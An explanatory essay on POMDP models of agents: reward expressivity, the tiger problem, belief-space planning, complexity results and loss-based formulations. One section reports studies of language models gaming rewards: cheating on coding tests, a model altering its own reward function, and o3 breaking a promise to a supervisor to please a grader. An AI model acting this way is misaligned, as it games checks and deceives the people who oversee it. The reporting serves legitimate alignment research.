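Experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others show that people often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person may have coherent goals but pursue them badly. This defends the theorem against the experiments, but anyone trying to learn a person's goals from her choices still has to decide, when those choices conflict, whether her goals are incoherent or she has made a mistake.

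### Wants that rewards cannot express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) began with tasks and looked for rewards to match. In their setting, Alice wants a learning agent, Bob, to perform a task, and she can communicate it only by choosing his reward function. Bob sees the state of the world, and his rewards cannot depend on earlier states or actions. Alice may define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible sequences of events. For each type of definition, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no suitable reward function.

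One of their examples has the structure of "exclusive or". Bob visits two rooms in turn and must light either a red or a blue lamp in each. Alice will accept any policy that uses different colours in the two rooms. Whatever rewards she chooses, a policy's value is the sum of the values of its choices in the two rooms. The two acceptable policies, red-blue and blue-red, therefore have the same combined value as red-red and blue-blue, because each pair includes each colour once in each room. If both acceptable policies are optimal, the other two must be optimal as well, so Bob has no reason to avoid them.

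Lighting a red lamp in the left room makes Bob prefer blue in the right room, and lighting a blue lamp makes him prefer red. This violates the fifth axiom, under which an earlier step can weaken a later preference, since γ(x) can be less than 1, but cannot reverse it. Alice can solve the problem by including the colour of the last lamp in the state. The reward can then depend on that colour, although Bob has to remember it. Many apparent limits of reward similarly depend on what the modeller includes in the state. However, a state with enough memory for every possible want would have to contain the whole history.

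Abel and colleagues drew random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, they found some tasks that no reward function could express. The proportion that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. But even when a task has a suitable reward function in each of several environments, there may be no single function that works in all of them.

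Some wants concern what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Someone may want to be the sort of person who would run into a burning building, but never come across a fire. No reward function can rank the brave policy above the cowardly one if both lead to the same events. Bowling and colleagues define goals as preferences over what happens, which excludes such wants by assumption.

Constraints cause a different problem. Suppose a taxi firm wants to earn as much as possible while averaging no more than one scrape per shift. A fast route earns 10 with two scrapes, and a slow route earns 5 with none. The firm prefers the slow route because the fast one breaks the limit. Now suppose half of all shifts, chosen at random, will be cancelled, with no earnings and no scrapes. The fast route now averages one scrape and earns 5 on average, while the slow route earns 2.5, so the firm prefers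 the fast route. This reversal violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints on averages can break the axioms. Whether this counts against rewards or against the firm is debatable. A limit on averages makes sense for a fleet, but it is strange for a passenger to think a route safe enough because the trip might have been cancelled.

Rewards that depend only on hidden states and actions also cannot represent an agent's desire to know something for its own sake, a problem that does not arise when the agent sees the state. Suppose an agent wants to know where the tiger is and doesn't mind which side it is on. It should be equally happy with a belief of 0 or 1, and less happy with 0.5. But the expected reward of any action, Σ b(s) r(s,a), is linear in b, so its value at 0.5 is halfway between its values at 0 and 1 and cannot be lower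 than both. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) therefore lets the reward depend on the belief state. It shows that if this reward is a convex function of the belief, roughly one that curves upwards towards certainty, the value function is also convex, and existing planning methods can handle it approximately.

### A clean room and the sight of a clean room

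Xu and Hubinger classify the wants of an agent, such as a cleaning robot, by whether they concern its environment, its observations, its actions, its internal state, or some combination of these. They use what they call Cartesian world models, which are POMDPs without the reward and discount factor but with an internal state for the agent.

| What the want is about | What the robot wants | Effect of covering its camera with a photograph of a clean room |
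|---|---|---|
| Environment | The room to be clean | Leaves the want unsatisfied |
| Observations | To see a clean room | Satisfies the want |
| Actions | To sweep | Makes no difference |
| Internal state | To be confident that the room is clean | Satisfies the want only if the robot forgets the trick |

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for satisfying its want, minus 5 if it cleans the room and minus 1 if it covers the camera with the photograph. A robot that wants to see a clean room gets 10 − 5 = 5 from cleaning and 10 − 1 = 9 from covering the camera, so it covers the camera. A robot that wants the room to be clean also gets 5 from cleaning, but it gets −1 from covering the camera, so it cleans.

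If the second robot covered its camera, it would see the same image of a clean room, but its belief about the floor would not change. Its observation probabilities make that image equally likely for a covered camera whether the floor is clean or dirty. Someone else could still fool the robot by secretly covering the camera. It would then stop cleaning because it falsely believed the floor was clean, but if it came to suspect the trick, it would have a reason to check.

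The robots behave identically until one of them discovers that it can cover its camera, so anyone who has watched them only in ordinary rooms cannot tell what each one wants. Even a person who refuses to enter a perfect simulation might, in principle, care only about her observations, if she intensely dislikes seeing herself enter it. That explanation fits her behaviour but is more complicated than supposing that she cares about the real world.

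An ordinary POMDP reward r(s,a) can represent wants about the environment and about actions. A modeller can also represent wants about observations or about the agent's internal state by adding the latest observation or the internal state to s. Active inference defines its goal distributions directly over observations.

The reward hypothesis could describe either robot. If the agent must be able to calculate its reward from its own observations, the hypothesis describes the robot that wants to see a clean room. Bowling and colleagues call such goals "subjective". In their "objective" case, the preferences belong to a designer who may observe more than the agent does. Their theorem applies to both cases because it allows the steps of a history to be anything, including pairs of a hidden state and an action.

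### Different rewards, same behaviour

Several changes to a reward function leave the best policy the same. One is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. If the rewards in the tiger problem were −1,000, 100 and −10, the agent should listen and open doors exactly as before.

Adding a constant to every reward is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of policies only if the agent cannot affect the number of steps. Over a fixed ten steps, an extra 2 per step adds 20 to every policy's total. But in the tiger problem the agent decides how long to listen, and an extra 2 changes the reward for listening from −1 to +1. With no discounting, the agent should then listen for ever. This is why the rewards in Bowling and colleagues' theorem can be rescaled but cannot have a constant added to them, although a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility allows both.

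Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found another safe change. They were studying reward shaping, in which a trainer gives a learner extra rewards for making progress. They let Φ(s), the potential, be any function of the state, and considered an extra reward for moving from s to s' of

γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Over a sequence of steps, the discounted extra rewards are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. The positive term in each reward cancels with the negative term in the next. If the potential is zero when the task ends, or if discounting shrinks the last term to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent started, so it cannot affect which policy is best.

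Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, illustrate this with a runner training for a marathon who motivates herself by trying to beat her previous day's time. If she counts improvements but not setbacks, her best plan is to alternate slow and fast days. To avoid this, she has to count setbacks as heavily as improvements. The same mistake is possible in the tiger problem if the agent earns a bonus of 2 whenever a growl makes it more certain, but loses nothing when a growl makes it less certain. The average bonus from each listen then exceeds the penalty for listening, so without discounting the agent should again listen for ever. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that did not come from a potential.

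They also proved that any other reward added for moving between states changes the optimal policy in some environment, although it may be harmless in a particular one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result to the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies. These results matter for inferring rewards because even perfect knowledge of an agent's optimal policy leaves many reward functions possible.

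### Reward as one notation for goals

If different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, the particular numbers cannot be what an agent wants. Abel and Ho use this argument to challenge the place of reward in theories of goals. They compare a reward function to a sentence, with the numbers as its syntax and a preference among policies as its meaning. Adding a potential is like rewriting "Rex chased the cat" as "the cat was chased by Rex", which changes the form but not the meaning.

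Reward is one of many notations for what an agent wants. Abel and Ho list about ten alternatives, including goals with constraints, goals ranked in strict order of priority, and temporal logic formulas, which can express conditions such as "never enter the kitchen before washing". They class most of these as more expressive than a reward that depends only on the current state. They suggest that reward became standard largely because it makes planning easy to compute.

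The choice of notation also matters to a theory of minds. Someone who wants to eat out less could instead aim to cook at home more. The two goals lead to roughly the same behaviour, but the second is easier to plan for, since she can start by thinking of a dish. People also need to combine goals. A person who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury trains more gradually than she would with the first goal alone. To work out how, she has to combine the goals and then plan again, because she cannot get the answer by averaging the behaviour that suits each goal separately.

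Abel and Ho's argument is a weaker objection to POMDPs as predictors of choices than as models of mental states. They expect that any account of goals can be expressed as some kind of preference, and where those preferences satisfy the five axioms, a reward function captures them completely. But a reward function that predicts someone's choices well is weak evidence that her mind contains anything like one.

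### Rewards that describe an agent and rewards that train it

The word "reward" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In a POMDP model of an agent, the reward function describes what the agent wants, while in reinforcement learning, reward is a signal that a training algorithm uses to adjust the agent. De Font Reaulx notes that theories of natural agents use one quantity in both roles, so it has to be simple enough to match innate signals in the brain and also be what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve.

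Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that what an agent wants generally differs from the reward used to train it. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processes in the robot led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later work out that it could press the button itself, but it has no particular reason to, because training has strengthened its processes for collecting rubbish, not for getting the button pressed. A reward for rubbish in bins best describes what this robot wants. Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly according to the rewards it gets.

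What an agent is rewarded for and what it wants can differ even when it has no reward button to press. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game, but it learned to run to the right. During training, wanting the coin and wanting to run right explained its behaviour equally well.

Turner's argument is less secure for language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner accepts this in a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, and now thinks it more likely that training will produce agents that pursue reward itself. But the essay distinguishes such agents from models that cheat on tasks, for example by writing the expected test results into their code. It also cites an experiment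 in which Anthropic's model Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. One reply to the essay suggests an intermediate possibility, that models such as OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what training rewarded than to what people intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models' choices depend on what they believe is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. If an agent wants high scores, changing its belief about what earns them should change its behaviour. They trained copies of a model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts. In one, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, with the preferences reversed in the other. The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete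 only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3, before any safety training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader in both cases, against what it had learned about its developers' wishes. Højmark and colleagues found a similar upward trend on average across 14 coding evaluations. In a separate experiment, training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

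These results show that reinforcement learning can make a model's choices depend more on its beliefs about reward, which is hard to reconcile with the example of the rubbish-collecting robot. They do not show that the model wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Turner's stricter definition requires an agent to reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, a choice the model did not face in the promise-breaking experiment.

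## Choosing actions from beliefs and rewards

An agent that is 85% sure the tiger is behind the left door can open the right door or listen again. Listening has an immediate reward of −1 but may help the agent choose a door later, so comparing immediate rewards is not enough. The agent also has to work out what it would do after each growl it might hear, and how much reward it could then expect.

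### A decision problem whose states are beliefs

The agent cannot see the state of the world, but it knows its own belief state, so it can plan as if it were in an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. Kaelbling and colleagues call this the belief MDP. In it, the probability of moving from belief b to belief b' is the probability of making an observation that leads to b'.

An optimal policy for the belief MDP is also optimal for the original POMDP, provided the agent updates its beliefs correctly. However, the belief MDP has many more states. The tiger problem has two hidden states, but its belief MDP has a state for every number between 0 and 1.

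The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, defines the value of each action and each belief:

Q(b,a) = Σₛ b(s) r(s,a) + γ Σₒ P(o|b,a) V(b')

V(b) = maxₐ Q(b,a)

The first sum is the reward the agent expects immediately, and the second is the reward it expects later. P(o|b,a) is the probability of making observation o, and is also the divisor in the belief update. V(b') is the most reward the agent could expect from the belief it would hold after that observation, and γ discounts this because it comes a step later. The second line sets the value of a belief equal to the value of the best action the agent can take when it holds that belief.

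V appears on both sides of its equation, so the agent needs a starting point. If there is a time limit, it can work backwards from V = 0, when no actions are left, to the values with one action left, then two, and so on. If there is no limit and γ is below 1, repeating this calculation brings V ever closer to the true values. Kaelbling and colleagues stop when two successive rounds differ by less than ε at every belief. An agent that acts on the latest values then loses at most 2εγ/(1 − γ) compared with acting optimally, which is 0.18 for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01.

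The agent calculates all of this with its own internal model. If the model is wrong, Q(b,a) is only what the agent expects to earn, not what it will earn on average.

### Solving the tiger problem

Let p be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right door gains 10 with probability p and loses 100 otherwise, so it is worth

10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100.

This is −45 when p is 0.5, −6.5 when p is 0.85, and about 6.7 when p is 0.97. Opening the left door is symmetric, so we only need to consider values of p from 0.5 upwards.

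With one action left, listening is worth −1, because the growl comes too late to use. The agent should open the right door only if 110p − 100 is greater than −1, which means p must be above 0.9. If neither door is that likely to be safe, the agent listens, because listening then has the highest expected reward of its three actions.

With two actions left and p = 0.85, the agent can use what it hears. There is a 0.745 chance that the next growl comes from the left. That would raise p to 0.97, and the agent would open the right door, for an expected 6.68. There is a 0.255 chance that the growl comes from the right. That would return p to 0.5, and the agent would spend its last action listening, for −1. Listening now is therefore worth

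−1 + 0.745 × 6.68 + 0.255 × (−1) ≈ 3.7.

Opening the door immediately has a value of −6.5. Its value loss, meaning how far it falls short of the best action, is about 10.2.

The chance to hear another growl also raises the threshold for opening a door. With two actions left, p must be above about 0.969, compared with 0.9 when only one action is left. An agent that has heard two growls from the left is only slightly above this threshold, so opening the right door is worth slightly more than listening again (6.68 versus 6.62).

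With no limit on listening, the agent should keep listening until it has heard three more growls from one side than from the other. A larger difference makes a mistake less likely but takes longer to reach.

| Lead required before opening | Chance of choosing the safe door | Average number of listens | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
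| 4 | 99.9% | 5.7 | 4.2 |

Waiting for a lead of four would reduce the risk of meeting the tiger by less than half a percentage point, which isn't worth another one and a half listens.

The best policy depends on how accurately the agent hears and how many actions it has left. In Kaelbling and colleagues' repeating version, which discounts later rewards, the agent should listen until it has heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other. When they reduced the accuracy of hearing from 85% to 65%, the required difference rose to five. They also found that with two actions left, the agent in their version should always listen first, however sure it is. Opening a door moves the tiger at random, so an agent that opened one immediately would have to choose its last action with no information about where the tiger was.

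### Why information has value

The reward function in the tiger problem gives no reward for knowing where the tiger is. Listening has value only because it can improve a later choice. To measure this value, suppose the agent has one action left and can first hear a growl without a penalty. The growl's value is the expected reward the agent can achieve after hearing it minus the expected reward it can achieve without it.

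| Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward without the growl | Expected reward with the growl | Worth of the growl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.85 | −1 | 4.72 | 5.72 |
| 0.97 | 6.68 | 7.62 | 0.94 |
| 0.995 | 9.40 | 9.40 | 0 |

At 0.995 the growl is worthless because the agent will open the right door whatever it hears. At 0.5 it is worthless because neither growl would make the agent confident enough to open a door, even though the growl changes the agent's belief much more there than in any other row of the table. Information has value only if it could change what the agent does, however much it changes the agent's belief. At 0.97 the growl could change the agent's choice, but it is worth slightly less than the usual penalty of 1 for listening.

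Pieces of information can also be worth more together than separately. At a belief of 0.5, one free growl is worth nothing but two are worth 5.72, because two growls from the same side are enough to justify opening a door. An agent therefore has to plan more than one growl ahead to see any benefit in listening.

This makes it hard to tell curiosity from ordinary planning. An agent that gives up reward to listen may want only the treasure. Even an agent that listens when the growl is useless may be choosing the action with the highest expected reward, as it does when its belief is 0.5 and it has one action left. There would be better evidence of curiosity if an agent that was 99.5% sure and had two actions left listened before opening the door, because it would lose 1 unit of reward for a growl that could not affect its choice. Explaining that would take something like the belief-dependent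 rewards of Araya and colleagues, or a different internal model.

### The shape of the value function

A plan for a fixed number of steps, which Kaelbling and colleagues call a policy tree, specifies a first action and what to do after each possible observation. A given plan has one expected total reward if the tiger is on the left and another if it is on the right. If the agent believes the tiger is on the left with probability p, the plan's value is the average of these two numbers, weighted by p and 1 − p, so a graph of its value against p is a straight line.

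At each belief the agent can choose whichever plan is best there, so V follows the highest line at every point. With two actions left, the tiger problem has 11 plans, but only five are best at any belief. From left to right, as p rises from 0 to 1, the graph of V has five pieces:

- a steep fall from 10 to about 6.6 at p = 0.03, where the agent should open the left door;
- a gentler fall to −2 at p = 0.39, where it should listen and then open the left door if it hears the tiger on the right;
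- a flat stretch at −2 until p = 0.61, where it should listen twice;
- a gentle rise to about 6.6 at p = 0.97, where it should listen and then open the right door if it hears the tiger on the left;
- a steep rise to 10 at p = 1, where it should open the right door.

The graph looks like a bowl with straight sides. Mathematicians call such a function piecewise linear and convex. With three hidden states, V is a bowl made of flat facets above the triangle of beliefs. With a time limit, V has finitely many pieces because there are only finitely many plans. With no limit and a discount factor below 1, V is still convex but may have infinitely many pieces, though a function with finitely many pieces can approximate it as closely as the modeller likes.

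Because the curve is bowl-shaped, or convex, an agent with a correct internal model never expects to lose by receiving free information. For example, a free growl moves an agent's belief from 0.85 to either 0.97 or 0.5, and these two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average 0.85. On a convex curve, the weighted average of the heights at the two new beliefs is never less than the height at 0.85. The agent gains nothing where the curve is straight between the two new beliefs, which is why the growl was worthless at 0.5 and 0.995. If the internal model is wrong, information can do harm. The agent that mistakenly thinks echoes reverse the tiger's position is safer if it hears nothing.

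V can therefore favour certainty even though the reward function cannot, because the agent can choose a different plan at each belief.

### The cost of an exact solution

The number of possible plans grows extremely fast with the number of actions left. The tiger problem has 3 plans with one action left, 11 with two, 123 with three, 15,131 with four and about 229 million with five. Most plans are not the best at any belief, so exact algorithms try to discard them early or avoid generating them. Kaelbling and colleagues' witness algorithm starts with a few plans and searches for a belief at which some other plan would do better. It adds the best plan for that belief and repeats until no such belief remains. This works well on small problems, but the number of useful plans can grow exponentially.

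Better programming is unlikely to remove the difficulty. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) considered problems with finitely many states, actions and observations, and a time limit at most polynomial in the size of the problem. They proved that deciding whether some policy achieves a given expected total reward is PSPACE-complete. This means that a computer can solve the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, given enough time, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved this way. Complexity theorists generally believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

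When the agent can see the state, it can find an optimal policy in polynomial time. The extra difficulty therefore comes from partial observability, which can make the best action depend on a long history.

Restricting the agent to policies with a short description makes planning only slightly easier. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000) shows that finding the best such policy is NP^PP-complete. This class lies within PSPACE but is still believed to be intractable. Even calculating the expected reward of a given small policy is hard, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

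*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that when agents have only probabilistic information about the state and act over an infinite or indefinite period, no algorithm can always determine whether some policy's value exceeds a given threshold. This holds for total reward with or without discounting, for average reward per step, and for the goal of avoiding certain states.

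Their proof starts from probabilistic finite automata, machines that change state at random in response to each symbol they read. Such a machine is equivalent to a POMDP in which the agent learns nothing from its observations. A plan is then a list of actions, and the question is whether any list makes success likely enough. Nasu and Honda had proved in 1969 that this question is undecidable.

Discounting makes the result much less severe. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (1999), extended the undecidability to approximation without distinguishing between objectives. The 2003 version limits this extension to undiscounted objectives. With discounting, a computer can approximate the best value as closely as desired, because rewards in the distant future hardly count. In the repeating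 tiger problem with γ = 0.95, rewards after step 238 change the total by less than 0.01. The computer can narrow its estimate until it lies entirely above or below the threshold. It will continue for ever only if the best value exactly equals the threshold.

Both theorems still stand, and Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) cite the same limits. Rote (2024) strengthened the undecidability result in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* by constructing a machine equivalent to an agent with seven hidden states, at most six actions and no useful observations. The transition probabilities are fixed, and only the starting belief varies. No algorithm can determine, for every starting belief, whether some sequence of actions will raise the probability of one particular state above 1/7.

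The construction encodes the Post correspondence problem, which is undecidable. The problem is to decide whether word pairs from a given list, with repeats allowed, can be laid side by side so that the upper words and the lower words spell the same string. In Rote's machine, the starting belief encodes the first pair and each action adds another. The probabilities encode the two strings as decimal fractions, and the target state's probability exceeds 1/7 only when the strings match. An agent can therefore face a planning question that no general method answers, even if its world is tiny and it understands that world perfectly.

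### Approximate planning

Practical planners compute a policy that is good enough. Point-based value iteration, as Chattopadhayay and Halder describe it, calculates values only for a representative set of beliefs that the agent might reach. For each of these beliefs, it keeps the best plan it finds and the line that gives that plan's value at other beliefs. It estimates V at any other belief by taking the highest value that these lines give there. The estimate is never too high, because each line gives the value of a plan the agent could follow.

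But the computed value can be too low. Suppose the planner has two actions left and considers only the beliefs 0.03, 0.5 and 0.97. It keeps three plans: open the left door, listen twice, and open the right door. At 0.85 the best of these is worth −2, although the true value is 3.7. This is because the planner has discarded the plan of listening and then opening the right door if the growl comes from the left. Adding 0.85 to the set corrects this. In the full tiger problem, an agent that starts at 0.5 and stops at a lead of three can reach only seven beliefs, so a small set is enough. In larger problems, the planner has to find the important beliefs by simulating what the agent might do and observe.

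Monte Carlo tree search instead plans from the agent's current belief each time the agent has to act. In one version, POMCP, the planner draws a possible hidden state from the belief and simulates a sequence of actions and observations from there. It repeats this many times and records the average reward that followed each action. As it continues, it mostly simulates actions that have done well, but sometimes tries ones it has rarely tested. After the agent takes a real action and receives an observation, the planner keeps the simulated states consistent with that observation and uses them as the new belief. Because it doesn't calculate a probability for every state, it can handle problems with very many states.

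Planning by simulation may miss a rare disaster if the sample is small. If the agent assigns probability 0.85 to the tiger being behind the left door, opening the right door leads to the tiger in 15% of simulations. With 1,000 simulations, the planner will estimate the value of opening the right door at close to −6.5. With only five, there is a 44% chance that none includes the tiger and the planner estimates the value at 10.

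Some shortcuts ignore the value of information entirely. QMDP, for example, treats the world as fully observable after the current step. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem could also wait in silence, for a reward of −0.5. QMDP assumes that after either waiting or listening, the agent will know where the tiger is and collect a reward of 10. It therefore values waiting at 9.5 and listening at 9, so the agent waits for ever.

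All three methods need a model of the world, or at least a simulator. The complexity results apply to all three, but they concern the hardest problems in a class. Many individual problems are much easier, and a good approximation may be nearly optimal for them. Even so, a person, animal or computer in a world of realistic size can at best approximate exact reward maximisation.

An agent's choices therefore depend on how it plans as well as on what it believes and wants. An agent that simulates each action only five times will open the right door at a belief of 0.85 in about 44% of cases, even though it dislikes the tiger just as much. An observer who assumed exact planning could mistake this sampling error for indifference to the tiger.

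## Losses as an alternative to rewards

One can describe the agent in a POMDP as minimising a loss instead of maximising a reward, but researchers use the word "loss" for several different quantities. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed. A value loss is how much lower an action's value is than that of the best available action. Surprise is the negative logarithm of a probability, and active inference uses it to represent what an agent wants as well as what it believes.

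### Costs and undominated rules

Control theorists usually write the model with a cost c(s,a) = −r(s,a). In the tiger problem, the cost is 100 for opening the tiger's door, 1 for listening and −10 for opening the safe door. The Bellman equation takes a minimum instead of a maximum, and the bowl-shaped graph of V turns upside down. Every policy's expected cost is the negative of its expected reward, so the policy with the lowest expected cost also has the highest expected reward, and the agent's choices stay the same. Adding a constant to every cost can change those choices, as it can with rewards.

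In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald based a general theory of decisions on losses. In this theory, someone makes an observation that depends on an unknown state, then chooses an action whose loss depends on the same state. A decision rule gives an action for each possible observation. One rule dominates another if its expected loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. This comparison does not require prior probabilities for the states, so people with different priors can agree to avoid dominated rules.

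Suppose the agent in the tiger problem hears one free growl and then has one action.

| Rule | Expected loss if the tiger is on the left | Expected loss if the tiger is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door opposite the growl | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Listen, whatever the growl | 1 | 1 |
| Open the right door after a growl on the left, otherwise listen | −8.35 | 15.85 |
| Open the right door, whatever the growl | −10 | 100 |

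Always listening dominates opening the door opposite the growl. No rule dominates any of the other three, and each of them is best for some prior. If the agent's prior probability that the tiger is on the left is between 0.39 and 0.61, it should always listen. Between 0.61 and 0.98, it should open the right door only after a growl on the left, and above 0.98 it should open the right door whatever it hears.

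Wald's complete class theorems generalise this pattern. Under certain conditions, every undominated rule minimises expected loss for some prior, so McGregor and colleagues say that an observer can think of such a rule as Bayesian. *On Experiments* (2025) states that a rule is undominated if and only if it is optimal for some prior, but both directions of this equivalence need qualifications.

*Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) notes that the theorems depend on strong assumptions about compactness and continuity. The theorems hold for problems with finitely many states and actions if the agent may choose at random. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) explains that in other problems, an undominated rule may only be a limit of Bayesian rules. For example, someone estimating a temperature from one thermometer reading might report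 the reading itself. If the errors follow a bell curve and the loss is the squared error, no rule dominates this one, but it is optimal only in the limit as the prior spreads ever more evenly over all temperatures.

Conversely, a rule can be optimal for some prior and still be dominated. Suppose the agent has perfect hearing but starts out certain that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right door whatever it hears is then optimal, but this rule is dominated by opening the door opposite the growl, which does equally well if the tiger is on the left and much better if it is on the right.

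Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given and derived numbers for what an agent wants, whereas Wald's theorems take the losses as given and derive a prior. The theorems give no reason to prefer one prior to another, and being undominated is a weak standard, since always opening the right-hand door meets it. They also do not show that the agent has a prior in mind. An animal could follow the third rule in the table by reflex, and that rule would suit any prior between 0.61 and 0.98.

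### Value loss

The value loss of an action is V(b) − Q(b,a). With one action left and a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, listening is worth −1, opening the right door −6.5 and opening the left door −83.5. Listening therefore loses nothing, opening the right door loses 5.5 and opening the left door loses 82.5. Softmax choice, a model of imperfect agents, makes mistakes with larger value losses less likely.

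A policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible by exactly the expected sum of its value losses, with later losses discounted if γ is below 1. Suppose the agent can listen as many times as it likes but opens a door after hearing one growl. Listening first loses nothing. Opening the door then loses 12.7, which is the difference between the policy's expected reward of −7.5 and the best possible 5.2.

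Researchers often call this total "regret", although it differs from regret in the everyday sense. If an agent is 99.5% sure which door is safe, opens that door and meets the tiger, it will wish it had chosen differently, even though the value loss of its choice was zero.

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use value loss to measure how rational a trained agent is. They call an action perfectly rational if it has the highest true value in the environment where the agent is deployed. An agent's expected risk is the sum of its expected value losses over an episode in that environment. Since developers usually cannot measure this in advance, they also define an empirical risk, which is the average over training episodes. The difference between the two risks is the "rational risk gap".

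They split the gap into two parts. The extrinsic part comes from changes in the environment between training and deployment. Its upper bound grows with the distance between the old and new starting states and the distance between the old and new transition probabilities. In an episode of H steps, the starting-state term is proportional to H and the transition term to H², because the effects of changed transitions accumulate.

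The intrinsic part comes from the learning algorithm, which may generalise badly from the states it visited. The bound on this part is higher when the algorithm can represent a richer class of value functions. More training episodes shrink one term of the bound but not the others, so the theory does not guarantee that unlimited training will close the gap.

Qian and colleagues tested these ideas with a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns action values, in two small grid worlds. In Taxi, the agent carries passengers, and in Cliff Walking, it must avoid a drop. The environment replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones during training but not during deployment. The gap grew as the proportion of random actions in training rose from 0% to 70%. Varying the environment during training reduced the gap in both worlds.

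Penalising large network weights also reduced the gap, as the theory predicts for methods that restrict the class of value functions. The strongest penalty reduced the average gap from 35.3 to 15.1 in Taxi and from 206.7 to 150.1 in Cliff Walking. A penalty 10,000 times weaker did almost as well, with gaps of 16.2 and 162.7, but an intermediate one made no difference in Cliff Walking. Each setting had only five runs, so these results are better evidence that penalties help than that the gap depends on the penalty's strength.

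A small gap also does not show that an agent is rational, because an agent that makes equally bad choices in training and deployment has a gap of zero. Qian and colleagues checked that their agents earned reasonable rewards, but anyone using the measure would need to look at the losses as well as the gap.

Their measure is also unsuitable for judging an agent with incomplete information, because it assumes that the agent sees the state. Suppose the tiger is on the left, and the agent believes this with probability 0.85 and has one action left. The best action in that state is to open the right door, for a reward of 10. Listening therefore has a loss of 11, although it was the best choice given what the agent had heard. Averaged over both positions of the tiger, weighted by the agent's belief, every action's loss is exactly 11 higher than if it were compared with the best action at that belief,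 because the agent doesn't know where the tiger is.

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be rational relative to its own beliefs and still act suboptimally. They prefer the objective standard because looking inside large trained systems may be intractable, and because these systems' actions affect people. That standard is reasonable for assessing a self-driving car, but an observer who wants to know what an agent believes and wants has to calculate value losses at the agent's own beliefs, using the agent's internal model.

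### Surprise as a loss

Levine compares the utility maximiser with an "active predictor", which represents its goals as probabilities.

| | Utility maximiser | Active predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the world | Transition and observation probabilities | The same |
| What it wants | A utility u for each history | A goal distribution g over observations |
| How it forms beliefs | Exact Bayesian updating | The best approximation within an allowed family |
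| How it chooses a policy | Highest expected utility | Lowest expected free energy |

The surprise of an observation with probability p is −log p, so unlikely observations are more surprising. Suppose a creature's goal distribution gives a probability of 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. With natural logarithms, warmth has a surprise of 0.105 and cold 2.303. The creature can reduce its expected surprise by putting on a coat. The 0.9 represents a goal rather than a prediction, so the creature may be sure that it will freeze without the coat.

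To translate a goal distribution into a utility, one adds up its logarithms over the history:

u = Σₜ log g(oₜ)

Minimising expected surprise relative to g is then the same as maximising expected utility. Conversely, any bounded utility on observations can be written as log g plus a constant. But g depends only on observations, so a clean room and a convincing photograph of one get the same score.

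The active predictor uses variational free energy to update its beliefs. Let p(o,s) be the probability it gave to being in state s and observing o, which is the numerator in Bayes's rule, and let p(o) be the divisor. The free energy of a candidate belief q after observing o is

F(q,o) = Σₛ q(s) [log q(s) − log p(o,s)] = KL(q ‖ b') − log p(o).

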